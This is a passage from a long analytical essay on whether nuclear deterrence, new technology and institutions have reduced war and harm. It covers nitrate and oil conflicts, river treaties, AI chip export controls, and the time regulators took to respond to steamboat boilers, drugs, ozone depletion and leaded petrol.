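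Clauset's data also include every war between states, but the theory of the nuclear revolution is about states that both have nuclear weapons. The Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s counts against the long peace in this test, but it has no bearing on whether nuclear deterrence works because neither country had nuclear weapons. Clauset's result is therefore good evidence that the world as a whole did not become dramatically more peaceful after 1945, but weak evidence about nuclear rivals.

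The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion by counting only systemic wars, those that engulf the major powers. He found about two a century over the past five centuries, or a 2% chance each year, according to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?* At that rate, there is a 24% chance of going 70 years without one by luck. The chance would fall to 5% after about 150 years.

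Pinker had put the odds of the post-war peace at one in a thousand. The two estimates differ hugely, mainly because the two men counted different things. Pinker used all wars between great powers since 1495, and his figure implies roughly one every seven years. But many of those wars date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and no two European great powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914, long before nuclear weapons existed. By using this baseline, Pinker attributes to the years since 1945 a decline that began earlier. He did consider chance, however. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he points out that his chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends.

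Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the whole range of battle deaths and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a shift towards less deadly wars. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. If the pattern changed in both 1910 and 1950, the world wars may have been the exception, and the later peace partly a return to an earlier pattern. The timing also doesn't show that nuclear weapons caused the change, because the years around 1950 brought the NATO alliance and the recovery of Western Europe as well as the Soviet bomb.

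Dan Reiter, a political scientist who largely accepts Braumoeller's argument about the Cold War, was more hopeful about later years. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) observed that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia's conflict with Ukraine, and that no gap this long had occurred since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that run in 2022. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946, though it includes much smaller clashes than Clauset does. One was between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. They had also fought in 1999, and both times they stopped well short of using those weapons.

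### Deterrence, treaties or luck

States managed nuclear weapons in large part through the institutions they already had. Governments used their existing armies and diplomats to threaten retaliation, and they learned to avoid fighting one another directly. States also created modest new bodies by treaty, which helped limit the number of nuclear powers, but the world authority proposed in 1946 never came into being. These measures fall in the middle of the ladder of institutional responses, and the world got by with them. Nobody knows how much luck it also needed, and the long peace is too short to settle the question by counting wars.

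The end of New START offers a better test of whether the treaty or self-interest limited the two arsenals. The United States and Russia both have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles fairly quickly. If each stays near the old limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for years with no treaty in force, self-interest was probably the main restraint. If both soon go well beyond it, the treaty mattered more than its critics thought. After the treaty expired, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that both countries seemed poised to deploy more.

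Archives could help historians judge whether luck or good design prevented accidental nuclear war. For each false alarm, they would need to establish how many independent checks remained between the error and a launch. If there were usually several, the system was safer than the stories about Petrov and Arkhipov suggest, but if there was often only one, avoiding a launch depended on luck. Many Russian records remain closed, so nobody can yet count the checks for both sides.

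## Does new technology end conflict over resources or move it?

Rivalry over a resource in fixed supply, such as coastline, is zero-sum. People have long hoped that invention would end such rivalry by making the resource plentiful or providing a substitute. The history of nitrogen fertiliser is a good test of that hope. Between 1864 and 1884, states fought two wars in which natural deposits of it were at stake, and by 1913 a factory was making it with nitrogen from the air.

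### Guano, nitrate and ammonia

Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops can't absorb it in that form, so farmers relied on manure and plants such as clover for usable nitrogen. Seabird droppings rich in it had piled up over centuries on the dry Chincha Islands, 21 kilometres off Peru. Peru exported an estimated 12.7 million tons of this guano between 1840 and 1880, worth about £150 million, and for a time the revenue paid for more than half of the government's spending.

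In April 1864 a Spanish squadron seized the islands. Spain had never recognised Peru's independence, claimed old debts and was angry about an attack on Spanish settlers. The squadron left early in 1865, after Peru agreed to pay, but the humiliation helped to bring down Peru's president. Peru then joined Chile in a war against Spain, whose fleet shelled Valparaíso and fought an inconclusive battle at Callao in May 1866 before sailing away. Pride and imperial habit probably mattered more than fertiliser in starting the quarrel, but Spain took the islands because Peru could not do without the income from them.

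By 1874 the islands were nearly bare, and buyers were turning to sodium nitrate from the Atacama Desert, which Peru, Bolivia and Chile shared. A treaty that year let Bolivia tax mining in a disputed strip but fixed the rates for Chilean companies for 25 years, according to New World Encyclopedia's *War of the Pacific*. Bolivia raised the tax anyway in 1878. When a Chilean company refused to pay, Bolivia moved to auction its property, and 500 Chilean soldiers occupied the port of Antofagasta without a fight on 14 February 1879. Peru, which had a secret alliance with Bolivia and a state nitrate monopoly, was soon at war too. Chile captured Lima in 1881, and by 1884 it held Peru's nitrate province of Tarapacá and Bolivia's entire coast.

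Chile profited greatly from the conquest, and export taxes on nitrate later provided at least half of its government's revenue. Economists who simulated the trade without the conquest estimate that Chile would have earned about 80% less from nitrate over the rest of the century. *Linking war, natural resources and public revenues* describes how Peru's public finances nearly collapsed. It also argues that easy nitrate revenue discouraged Chile from building the administration it needed for more complicated taxes, a mild form of the resource curse.

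By 1913 Chile was exporting roughly 2.5 million tonnes of nitrate a year and supplying more than half of the world's commercial nitrogen. Its monopoly was already in danger. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber had made ammonia in his laboratory by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure:

N<sub>2</sub> + 3H<sub>2</sub> → 2NH<sub>3</sub>

Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, scaled up the process. The first plant opened at Oppau in 1913 and the next year was making about 20 tonnes of ammonia a day.

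Armies also needed nitrogen, because nitric acid is used to make explosives. When war began in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. German chemists converted ammonia into nitric acid instead, and by 1918 the Haber-Bosch plants were fixing about 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Historians often argue that without these plants Germany would have run out of ammunition well before 1918. That is plausible, though an older method of fixing nitrogen and stocks captured in Belgium also helped. The Haber-Bosch process made nitrate fields hardly worth conquering, but it first helped to prolong a much larger war that was fought over other things.

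After the war other countries built ammonia plants, and by the mid-1930s Chile supplied less than a tenth of the world's nitrogen. Nitrate lost most of its value, and no state has gone to war over it since. But Bolivia still wants its coast back, because a harbour is as valuable as it was before. In 2013 it took Chile to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Bolivia in 2018.

Nearly half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic ammonia, and most ammonia plants get their hydrogen from natural gas. Fertiliser production is therefore concentrated where gas is cheap, especially around the Persian Gulf. When the Iran war began on 28 February 2026 and the Strait of Hormuz closed, about a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade was at risk, according to Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*. By April, the price of urea,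 the most widely traded nitrogen fertiliser, had roughly doubled. By mid-November, oil exports from the Gulf were recovering, but *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that traffic through the strait was still about 65% below its pre-war level.

Governments can make such a shortage worse. China began restricting fertiliser exports in 2021 to keep prices low at home, and its urea exports fell from 5 or 6 million tonnes that year to 0.26 million in 2024, before recovering in 2025. Food Security Portal estimates that if China, Russia, Egypt and Indonesia sharply tightened their export limits, urea would cost $134 more a tonne. New ammonia plants take three to five years to build, so producers elsewhere cannot quickly fill the gap.

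Fertiliser still depends on a few places, but the danger has changed. The Iran war did not start over urea. A country without gas can buy fertiliser from several exporters, though at a painful price, whereas a government that wanted nitrate revenue in 1879 had to control the Atacama Desert, where the nitrate was mined.

### Oil and the Royal Navy

Navies were switching from coal to oil in the same years that chemists were making nitrate less important. A ton of oil took a warship much further than a ton of coal, and sailors could pump oil aboard at sea instead of shovelling coal. In 1912 Britain ordered its first battleships fuelled only by oil, though it had excellent coal and almost no oil of its own. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament in 1913 that safety in oil lay in "variety and variety alone". The next year the government paid £2.2 million for a controlling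 share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company.

By improving its ships, Britain had made oil strategically important, and it secured a supply by buying shares in an oil company. It later turned to force. British troops took the oil-rich province of Mosul at the end of the First World War, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, who had nationalised the company's oil. Such episodes have convinced many people that states regularly go to war for oil.

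The political scientist Emily Meierding tested that belief in her book *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020). She found 180 clashes between 1912 and 2010 over territory that held, or seemed to hold, oil or gas (Meierding 2020, *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*). They ranged from jets crossing a border to the world wars. She asked whether the attackers were trying to get the oil.

| Type of conflict | Number, 1912–2010 | Cases |
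|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war: a major war fought to obtain oil | None | |
| "Oil gambit": a desperate seizure by a regime that fears for its survival | 1 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 |
| "Oil campaign": an attack for oil during a war that began for other reasons | A few | Germany in the Caucasus and Japan in the Dutch East Indies, 1941–42 |
| "Oil spat": a brief, mostly bloodless clash | Fewer than 20 | Greece and Turkey, China and Vietnam, Guyana and Venezuela |
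| Fighting in oil-bearing territory for other reasons | Most of the rest | The Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, 1932–35; the Falklands War, 1982 |

*Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of Meierding's book, gives several reasons why states would fight over nitrate but not over oil. By 1912, nationalism had made foreign territory harder to occupy, and other states were more likely to punish conquest. Oil production also requires expensive equipment that fighting can destroy, and foreign investors, who avoid conquered land. Chile faced few of these difficulties in the Atacama, because the desert had few inhabitants, many of them Chilean, and Chilean companies were already working there.

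In *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests*, Jeff Colgan (2013) linked between a quarter and a half of all wars between states since 1973 to oil. But he agrees that people exaggerate the danger of wars to seize reserves, which are only one of the eight ways he says oil can lead to conflict. Others include oil money that pays for insurgents, disputes over shipping lanes and pipelines, and wars to stop one country from dominating the market.

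Colgan puts most weight on "petro-aggression", in which oil income frees a leader to take risks abroad. Most leaders who lose a war lose power, but a ruler with oil money can buy off opponents. Saddam Hussein stayed in office after leading Iraq into disastrous wars against Iran and over Kuwait. In *Petro-Aggression*, Colgan counted military disputes from 1945 to 2001, including threats and minor clashes. States that earned at least 10% of national income from oil exports averaged 0.69 disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other states. They started disputes at almost twice the rate of other states but were targets only 30% more often. If oil led to conflict mainly by attracting invaders, oil states should have stood out more as targets than as aggressors.

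Colgan says that the averages do not show that oil caused the aggression. Oil states also vary widely in how aggressive they are, and Saudi Arabia and Indonesia have been fairly peaceful towards their neighbours. He attributes the difference to revolutions, which tend to bring risk-takers to power and remove the people who might restrain them. Iran after 1979 and Libya under Gaddafi, which repeatedly invaded Chad, both fit this explanation.

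The two counts are compatible, because a war can involve oil in one of Colgan's eight ways without anyone fighting to own an oilfield. Colgan's test, "linked to oil," is loose and could include wars that would have happened anyway, while Meierding's category is so strict that it could leave out wars in which oil mattered. She attributes the invasion of Kuwait mainly to Saddam's belief, documented in captured Iraqi records, that the United States was trying to bring him down through low oil prices. Yet he expected Kuwait's oil to save him, and would have had much less reason to invade without it. She has strong evidence that greed for oil rarely starts wars, but weaker evidence that oil is unimportant once a regime is desperate.

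In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and within hours President Trump named oil as a leading motive. The raid was a difficult case for Meierding's theory. *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* (Meierding, 2026) examines it against four obstacles that usually deter countries from seizing oil. The attackers avoided two by leaving the oil industry undamaged and keeping troops offshore. The third, international punishment, did not apply because no other country was strong enough to impose it. The fourth, investment, remained, because restoring Venezuela's former output would take an estimated $100 billion over a decade and American oil companies were not eager to spend it. Meierding thinks the raid may be an outlier, since its planners had several other aims. It does show that these obstacles deter only leaders who take them seriously, and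 that they deter the strongest state least.

### Rivers

Macaulay and Hensel (2013), in *Natural Resources and Territorial Conflict*, expect claims to be closer to zero-sum when the resource is non-renewable or has direct military uses, as oil does. River water is renewable, but states cannot easily do without it or produce more of it, and journalists have predicted water wars for decades.

The geographer Aaron Wolf and colleagues at Oregon State University tested the prediction by collecting reports of dealings between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. Of 1,831 events, 1,228 were cooperative, 507 were hostile and 96 were neutral. Only 37 of the hostile events involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and its neighbours, the last in 1970. Governments signed 157 water treaties in the same period. Many of the cooperative events were only friendly statements, so the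 totals overstate how well countries cooperated. The low number of violent events is stronger evidence, because newspapers rarely fail to report an attack on a dam.

Geography partly explains this. A downstream state that fights for water has to hold the upstream land indefinitely, while a treaty can give both sides electricity and flood control. Wolf and colleagues also found that dryness was a poor predictor of disputes. Disputes were more likely when institutions lagged behind a rapid change, such as the construction of a large dam, and the countries had no treaty or joint commission able to deal with it.

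Two recent cases show the limits of water-sharing agreements. The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, signed in 1960, survived several wars, but India suspended its participation in April 2025 after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. Ethiopia opened a giant dam on the Blue Nile that September without the binding agreement Egypt had demanded. Egypt protested but did not attack.

### A bet on five metals

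In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine from population growth, accepted with two colleagues. They chose $200 worth of each of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the price of the basket fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

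Simon argued that high prices lead people to find new deposits, use less and invent substitutes. The Haber-Bosch process is a good example, but his ten-year wager with Ehrlich on metal prices was a poor test of the argument. Metals were expensive in 1980 and cheap in 1990, partly because a cartel that had kept the price of tin high collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the wager for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not.

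The wager also did not test whether cheap materials make states more peaceful. A metal can be affordable on average and still come largely from one country. China mines most of the world's tungsten, one of the five metals in Simon's winning bet. In February 2025 it began requiring licences for tungsten exports, on the day new American tariffs took effect.

### Whether conquest still pays

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell argued that victory in war could no longer make a nation richer. A modern country's wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, he wrote, so an invader who confiscated it would destroy it and frighten his own bankers too. If the invader left property alone, his citizens would gain nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, for example, the farmers kept their farms. Angell is often remembered for announcing that war had become impossible, but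 he expected governments to keep preparing for it for as long as they held the illusion that conquest pays.

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder, reached a similar conclusion by studying weapons in his six-volume work on future war, published in 1898. He calculated that rifles had become so fast and accurate that attackers in the open would die in enormous numbers and survivors would dig in. Armies of millions would then face each other from trenches until hunger, bankruptcy and revolution decided the result. He called war impossible, meaning that no great power could wage it without ruining itself.

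The First World War showed that governments would not avoid fighting just because war would make them poorer. The outcome was consistent with Angell's main claim, since even the victors ended up poorer and deep in debt. Much of what Bloch predicted also happened, including the trenches and the revolutions in Russia and Germany, but he underestimated how long governments could keep going by borrowing, printing money and finding substitutes such as synthetic nitrate.

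Other wars provide stronger evidence against Angell. Chile grew rich from conquered nitrate deposits, which were easy to tax and could not be moved. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) showed that a ruthless occupier can also extract a great deal from an industrial economy. By some estimates, Nazi Germany took more than a third of French output each year from 1941 to 1943. Angell was right that looting is a bad way to run a modern economy, but a conqueror who needs tanks within two years may loot it anyway.

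The political scientist Erik Gartzke revived the economic argument in "The Capitalist Peace" (2007), using disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. He gave three reasons for peace among capitalist countries. Developed economies gain less from taking land, because skills and finance are hard to seize. States with similar goals have less to fight about. And in a country open to foreign capital, threats scare investors away, so a leader who makes one shows that it is serious. Rivals can then settle before fighting starts. When Gartzke added these factors to his statistical model, democracy no longer had a clear effect on disputes.

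A 2011 reanalysis by Allan Dafoe found that this last result depended on missing data and questionable modelling choices, and that democracy mattered again after he corrected them. American protection could also explain the capitalist peace, as it could explain peace among democracies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is difficult to reconcile with the theory, since Russia's leaders knew how much foreign investment they stood to lose. Gartzke claimed only that open markets make war less likely. The evidence supports that claim fairly well among rich countries, but it doesn't support a general rule that technology has made land worthless.

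### Growth and zero-sum thinking

People may also fight because they believe that another group's gain must be their loss, a belief known as zero-sum thinking. In a study first released in 2023, the economists Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed about 20,400 Americans on whether they saw trade, wealth and relations between ethnic groups this way, and on how their parents and grandparents had lived. They found less zero-sum thinking among people whose families had moved up economically or had immigrated to the United States. Descendants of enslaved people showed more of it, which is understandable, since slavery enriched owners at the expense of the people they enslaved. In data from many countries, people who had grown up during faster economic growth also showed less zero-sum thinking.

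If growth causes the difference, a technology that makes most families richer could reduce conflict even over things it cannot make more of, and one that enriches a few while others lose their jobs could increase it. However, the link is only a correlation, and the American survey asked about policies such as immigration and redistribution. Its results may not extend to military competition, since voters who favour open trade may still support an arms race.

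### Chips, electricity and minerals

Countries also compete over the inputs to artificial intelligence. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and partly relaxed them in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China one of its stronger chips. China has responded by restricting mineral exports. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to stop production.

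China's draft rules of October 2026 would restrict exports of AI itself. They cover 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A model is a computer file that anyone can copy at almost no cost, so governments create any scarcity. The draft exempts technology that is already public, since nobody could take it back.

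The United States and China are each short of a resource the other has. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the Huawei site, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the United States. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In parts of the United States, electricity is scarce. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and says that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The two countries could gain a lot from trade, but they hold back because each fears how the other would use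 its gains, which is known as the problem of relative gains.

Producing more AI chips will not necessarily end conflict over them, because a country may want more computing power than its rival has. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. But Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. If the United States and a rival both double their computing power, both can do more, but the ratio between them stays the same.

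### Goods that nobody can multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people having less of them. Growth can give everyone a car but cannot put everyone in the top tenth of earners. The goods that states compete for also range from those that growth can provide to all to those that are positional.

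| Good | Can people make more of it? | What states can still fight over |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, by copying | Secrets and the right to use them |
| Fertiliser, energy, chips | Yes, but new plants take years | Raw materials, shipping routes, who has the most |
| River water | Only a little, though users can waste less | Dams and the timing of the flow |
| Land | Hardly, though better methods raise its yield | Harbours, borders, holy places |
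| Security | Sometimes, when defence is easier than attack | Weapons that also serve for attack |
| Rank | No | Rank itself |

Technology has repeatedly ended rivalry over goods in the second row by providing a substitute, though the substitute has usually needed inputs of its own. It has done far less to end rivalry over land, and nothing to end rivalry over rank. Security is the most important doubtful case. Submarine-based missiles may ease the security dilemma, but a lead in AI may not.

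The decline of oil could settle part of the argument. Meierding expects no drop in the number of conflicts as electric vehicles reduce demand, because in Meierding's view states were not fighting over oil. Colgan expects lower consumption to improve security, because aggressive rulers would have less money. If oil states that lose most of their revenue keep starting disputes at their old rate, Colgan's main mechanism is probably wrong. If their rate falls towards that of other countries, with no matching rise among exporters of lithium or copper, new technology will have reduced conflict instead of moving it.

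Chips offer a quicker test. Chinese companies are trying to make enough advanced chips for their own needs. If they succeed and the US and Chinese governments then relax their export controls, the conflict was mostly about supply. If the governments instead extend the controls to whatever input is scarce next, the conflict was about which country is more powerful, and building more chip factories will not end it.

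## How long have institutions taken to catch up with new technology?

Institutional lag is the time between the appearance of a technology's harm and a rule or body that brings it under control. Ogburn put it at about half a century for industrial accidents in the United States, and in other cases it has ranged from months to most of a century. Somebody usually has to make a rule because the people injured by an exploding boiler or a poisonous medicine are seldom the people who profit from it. This leaves less pressure to find a substitute than there is in a resource shortage, when high prices encourage people to look for one.

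| Hazard | Evidence of harm | Effective remedy | Lag | Toll in between | What prompted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1816 | 1852 | 36 years | About 3,270 deaths by 1848 | Repeated explosions |
| Untested medicines, US | 1933, when reformers sought a new law | 1938 | 5 years | Over 100 deaths from one product | The sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 |
| Thalidomide | 1961, after four years on sale | 1962 | Under a year | Over 10,000 malformed babies, counting from 1957 | Reports by two doctors |
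| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | Extra skin cancers, number uncertain | The Antarctic ozone hole, and substitutes |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | 2021 | 97 years | Perhaps a million or more early deaths a year in later decades | Catalytic converters, blood tests, a UN campaign |
| Climate change | 1988 | None yet | 38 years so far | No agreed count | Scientific warnings, with limited effect |
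| Covid-19 | January 2020 | December 2020, the first widely tested vaccines | 11 months | About 1.8 million reported deaths | The pandemic itself |

Choosing the dates required judgement, as it did for Ogburn. If the ozone case starts with the discovery of the Antarctic hole in 1985, the lag is two years instead of 13. Averaging the column would be a mistake because these are famous cases. The table omits dangers that regulators quietly prevented and obscure ones that nobody has ever controlled. It includes Covid-19, whatever the origin of the virus, as a test of how fast institutions can move.

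### Boilers on the western rivers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of wood and few skilled mechanics. Most of their boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level then fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

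Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people near Memphis. Congress passed no law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. The institute blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into explosive gases. It printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

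In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the first federal safety regulation within months, but it was weak. It required two boiler inspections a year and set no standards for them. An inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

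The Act of 1852 created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and tested each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. The working pressure itself could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes the law to seven boiler explosions that killed more than 700 people in eight months. Figures in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) imply that explosions on the western rivers killed about 240 people in all of 1852, so the higher toll is doubtful unless it includes deaths from fires or on other waters.

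By the same figures, explosions there killed about 90 people in 1825–29, 900 in 1848–52 and 230 in 1853–57. Langlois and colleagues dispute the usual story that an unregulated industry was out of control until Congress stepped in. They point out that traffic had grown enormously and travel was already getting safer. Deaths per million person-miles averaged 0.27 in 1825–37, 0.09 in 1839–52 and 0.03 in 1853–60. Using statistical tests, they found no effect from the 1838 law but a clear one from the 1852 law. Explosions per mile from 1853 to 1860 were roughly 60% below the earlier trend.

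Some of that credit may belong to better pumps, gauges and iron, which spread at about the same time. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules. That is hard to believe of the original report, which few boatmen saw, but more plausible of the summary, of which the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies in 1849. Their evidence is strongest on the contrast between the two laws. The government responded to disaster quickly with the first, but took another 14 years to pass a more effective one.

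### Two drug disasters

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had used safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze, and the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

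The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists. They searched sales slips, questioned salesmen and in one case found a bottle on a patient's grave. With help from doctors and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA's legal grounds were that the company had called the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

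A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*. President Roosevelt signed a stronger version on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

Thalidomide tested that law. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and the Australian obstetrician William McBride separately linked it to severe birth defects in 1961. Many countries had banned it by March 1962. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA had refused since 1960 to approve it without more evidence of safety. Its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell,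 had meanwhile distributed it to about 20,000 patients in what the firm called clinical trials, and the FDA identified 17 American babies the drug had harmed.

Ballentine credits the 1938 law with saving the country from a much larger disaster. The cardiologist Helen Taussig, who publicised the danger, was convinced that the American system would have let such a drug through. Both views are reasonable, because the law let Kelsey refuse approval but made it automatic after 60 days if the FDA did nothing.

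Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his reform bill was losing momentum when he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed the bill that October without the price controls. Under the new law, companies had to prove that drugs worked, most patients in trials had to give informed consent, and the FDA had to approve each drug explicitly. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but it did address a real problem. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 turned out to be ineffective.

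The average number of new drugs approved each year fell from 46.2 before the 1962 amendments to 15.7 in the following decade. Critics blamed the amendments for keeping useful medicines from patients. Some of the missing drugs presumably did not work, but the totals cannot show how many.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but companies kept making the gases for other uses. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The readings were so extreme that the scientists first suspected their instruments. NASA's satellites had recorded the thinning for years, but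 automated checks had marked the data as errors, according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026).

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries more time. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country gained little by refusing to join. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the gases completely. Within a decade of the treaty, production had fallen by more than 80%.

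The industry's structure helped. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that DuPont, the largest producer, had a quarter of the world market. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that an international ban would create a market for DuPont's more expensive substitutes. DuPont already faced the threat of American regulation, so it had good reason to want its foreign competitors under the same rules.

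The United States also had less reason than usual in negotiations to wait for others. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) emphasises that official estimates showed large benefits to Americans at a low cost, even if the country acted alone. The most powerful country did better by cutting CFCs whatever the others did, whereas states A and B in the arms-race game each did better by arming, whatever the other did.

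Public alarm probably mattered less than people remember. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88, a few months after the treaty was signed, in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. This is good evidence that a frightened public did not force the treaty through, though the poll cannot measure how the ozone hole affected the negotiators.

The damage has continued after the remedy because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 ozone hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The American atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), attributes the greater ozone loss in 2026 to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on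 track.

### Leaded petrol

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that the compound tetraethyl lead made engines run better, as Michigan Public (2021) recounts. By 1924 workers who made it were dying of lead poisoning, and doctors warned against putting it in fuel. Producers suspended sales in 1925. In 1926 an official committee found no grounds for a ban but asked for more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

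Lead from car exhaust harmed people gradually, and nobody could trace a heart attack or a child's poor schoolwork to a particular tank of petrol. In the 1970s American regulators began requiring unleaded fuel, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned up other pollutants. Blood tests then showed that Americans' lead levels were falling along with sales of leaded petrol, which made the fuel much harder to defend.

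The remedy took decades more to spread. In 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Refineries also needed investment to make unleaded fuel. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country using it, stopped in July 2021.

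UNEP estimates that the ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The figure is rough because it depends on models of how lead affects heart disease and other conditions, but even if it is several times too high, the delay killed far more people than steamboats ever did. Rich countries took roughly half a century to act, and the rest of the world took most of another half-century to follow, so rules can spread as slowly as machines.

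### Climate change and Covid-19

Governments set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988 and agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but it took effect only in 2005, without the United States, whose Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty of that kind. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the few companies that made CFCs had substitutes, whereas nobody had a quick replacement for coal, oil and gas. Solar panels and batteries have since become cheap, so that explanation is getting weaker, but the owners of existing mines, wells and power stations still have a lot to lose.

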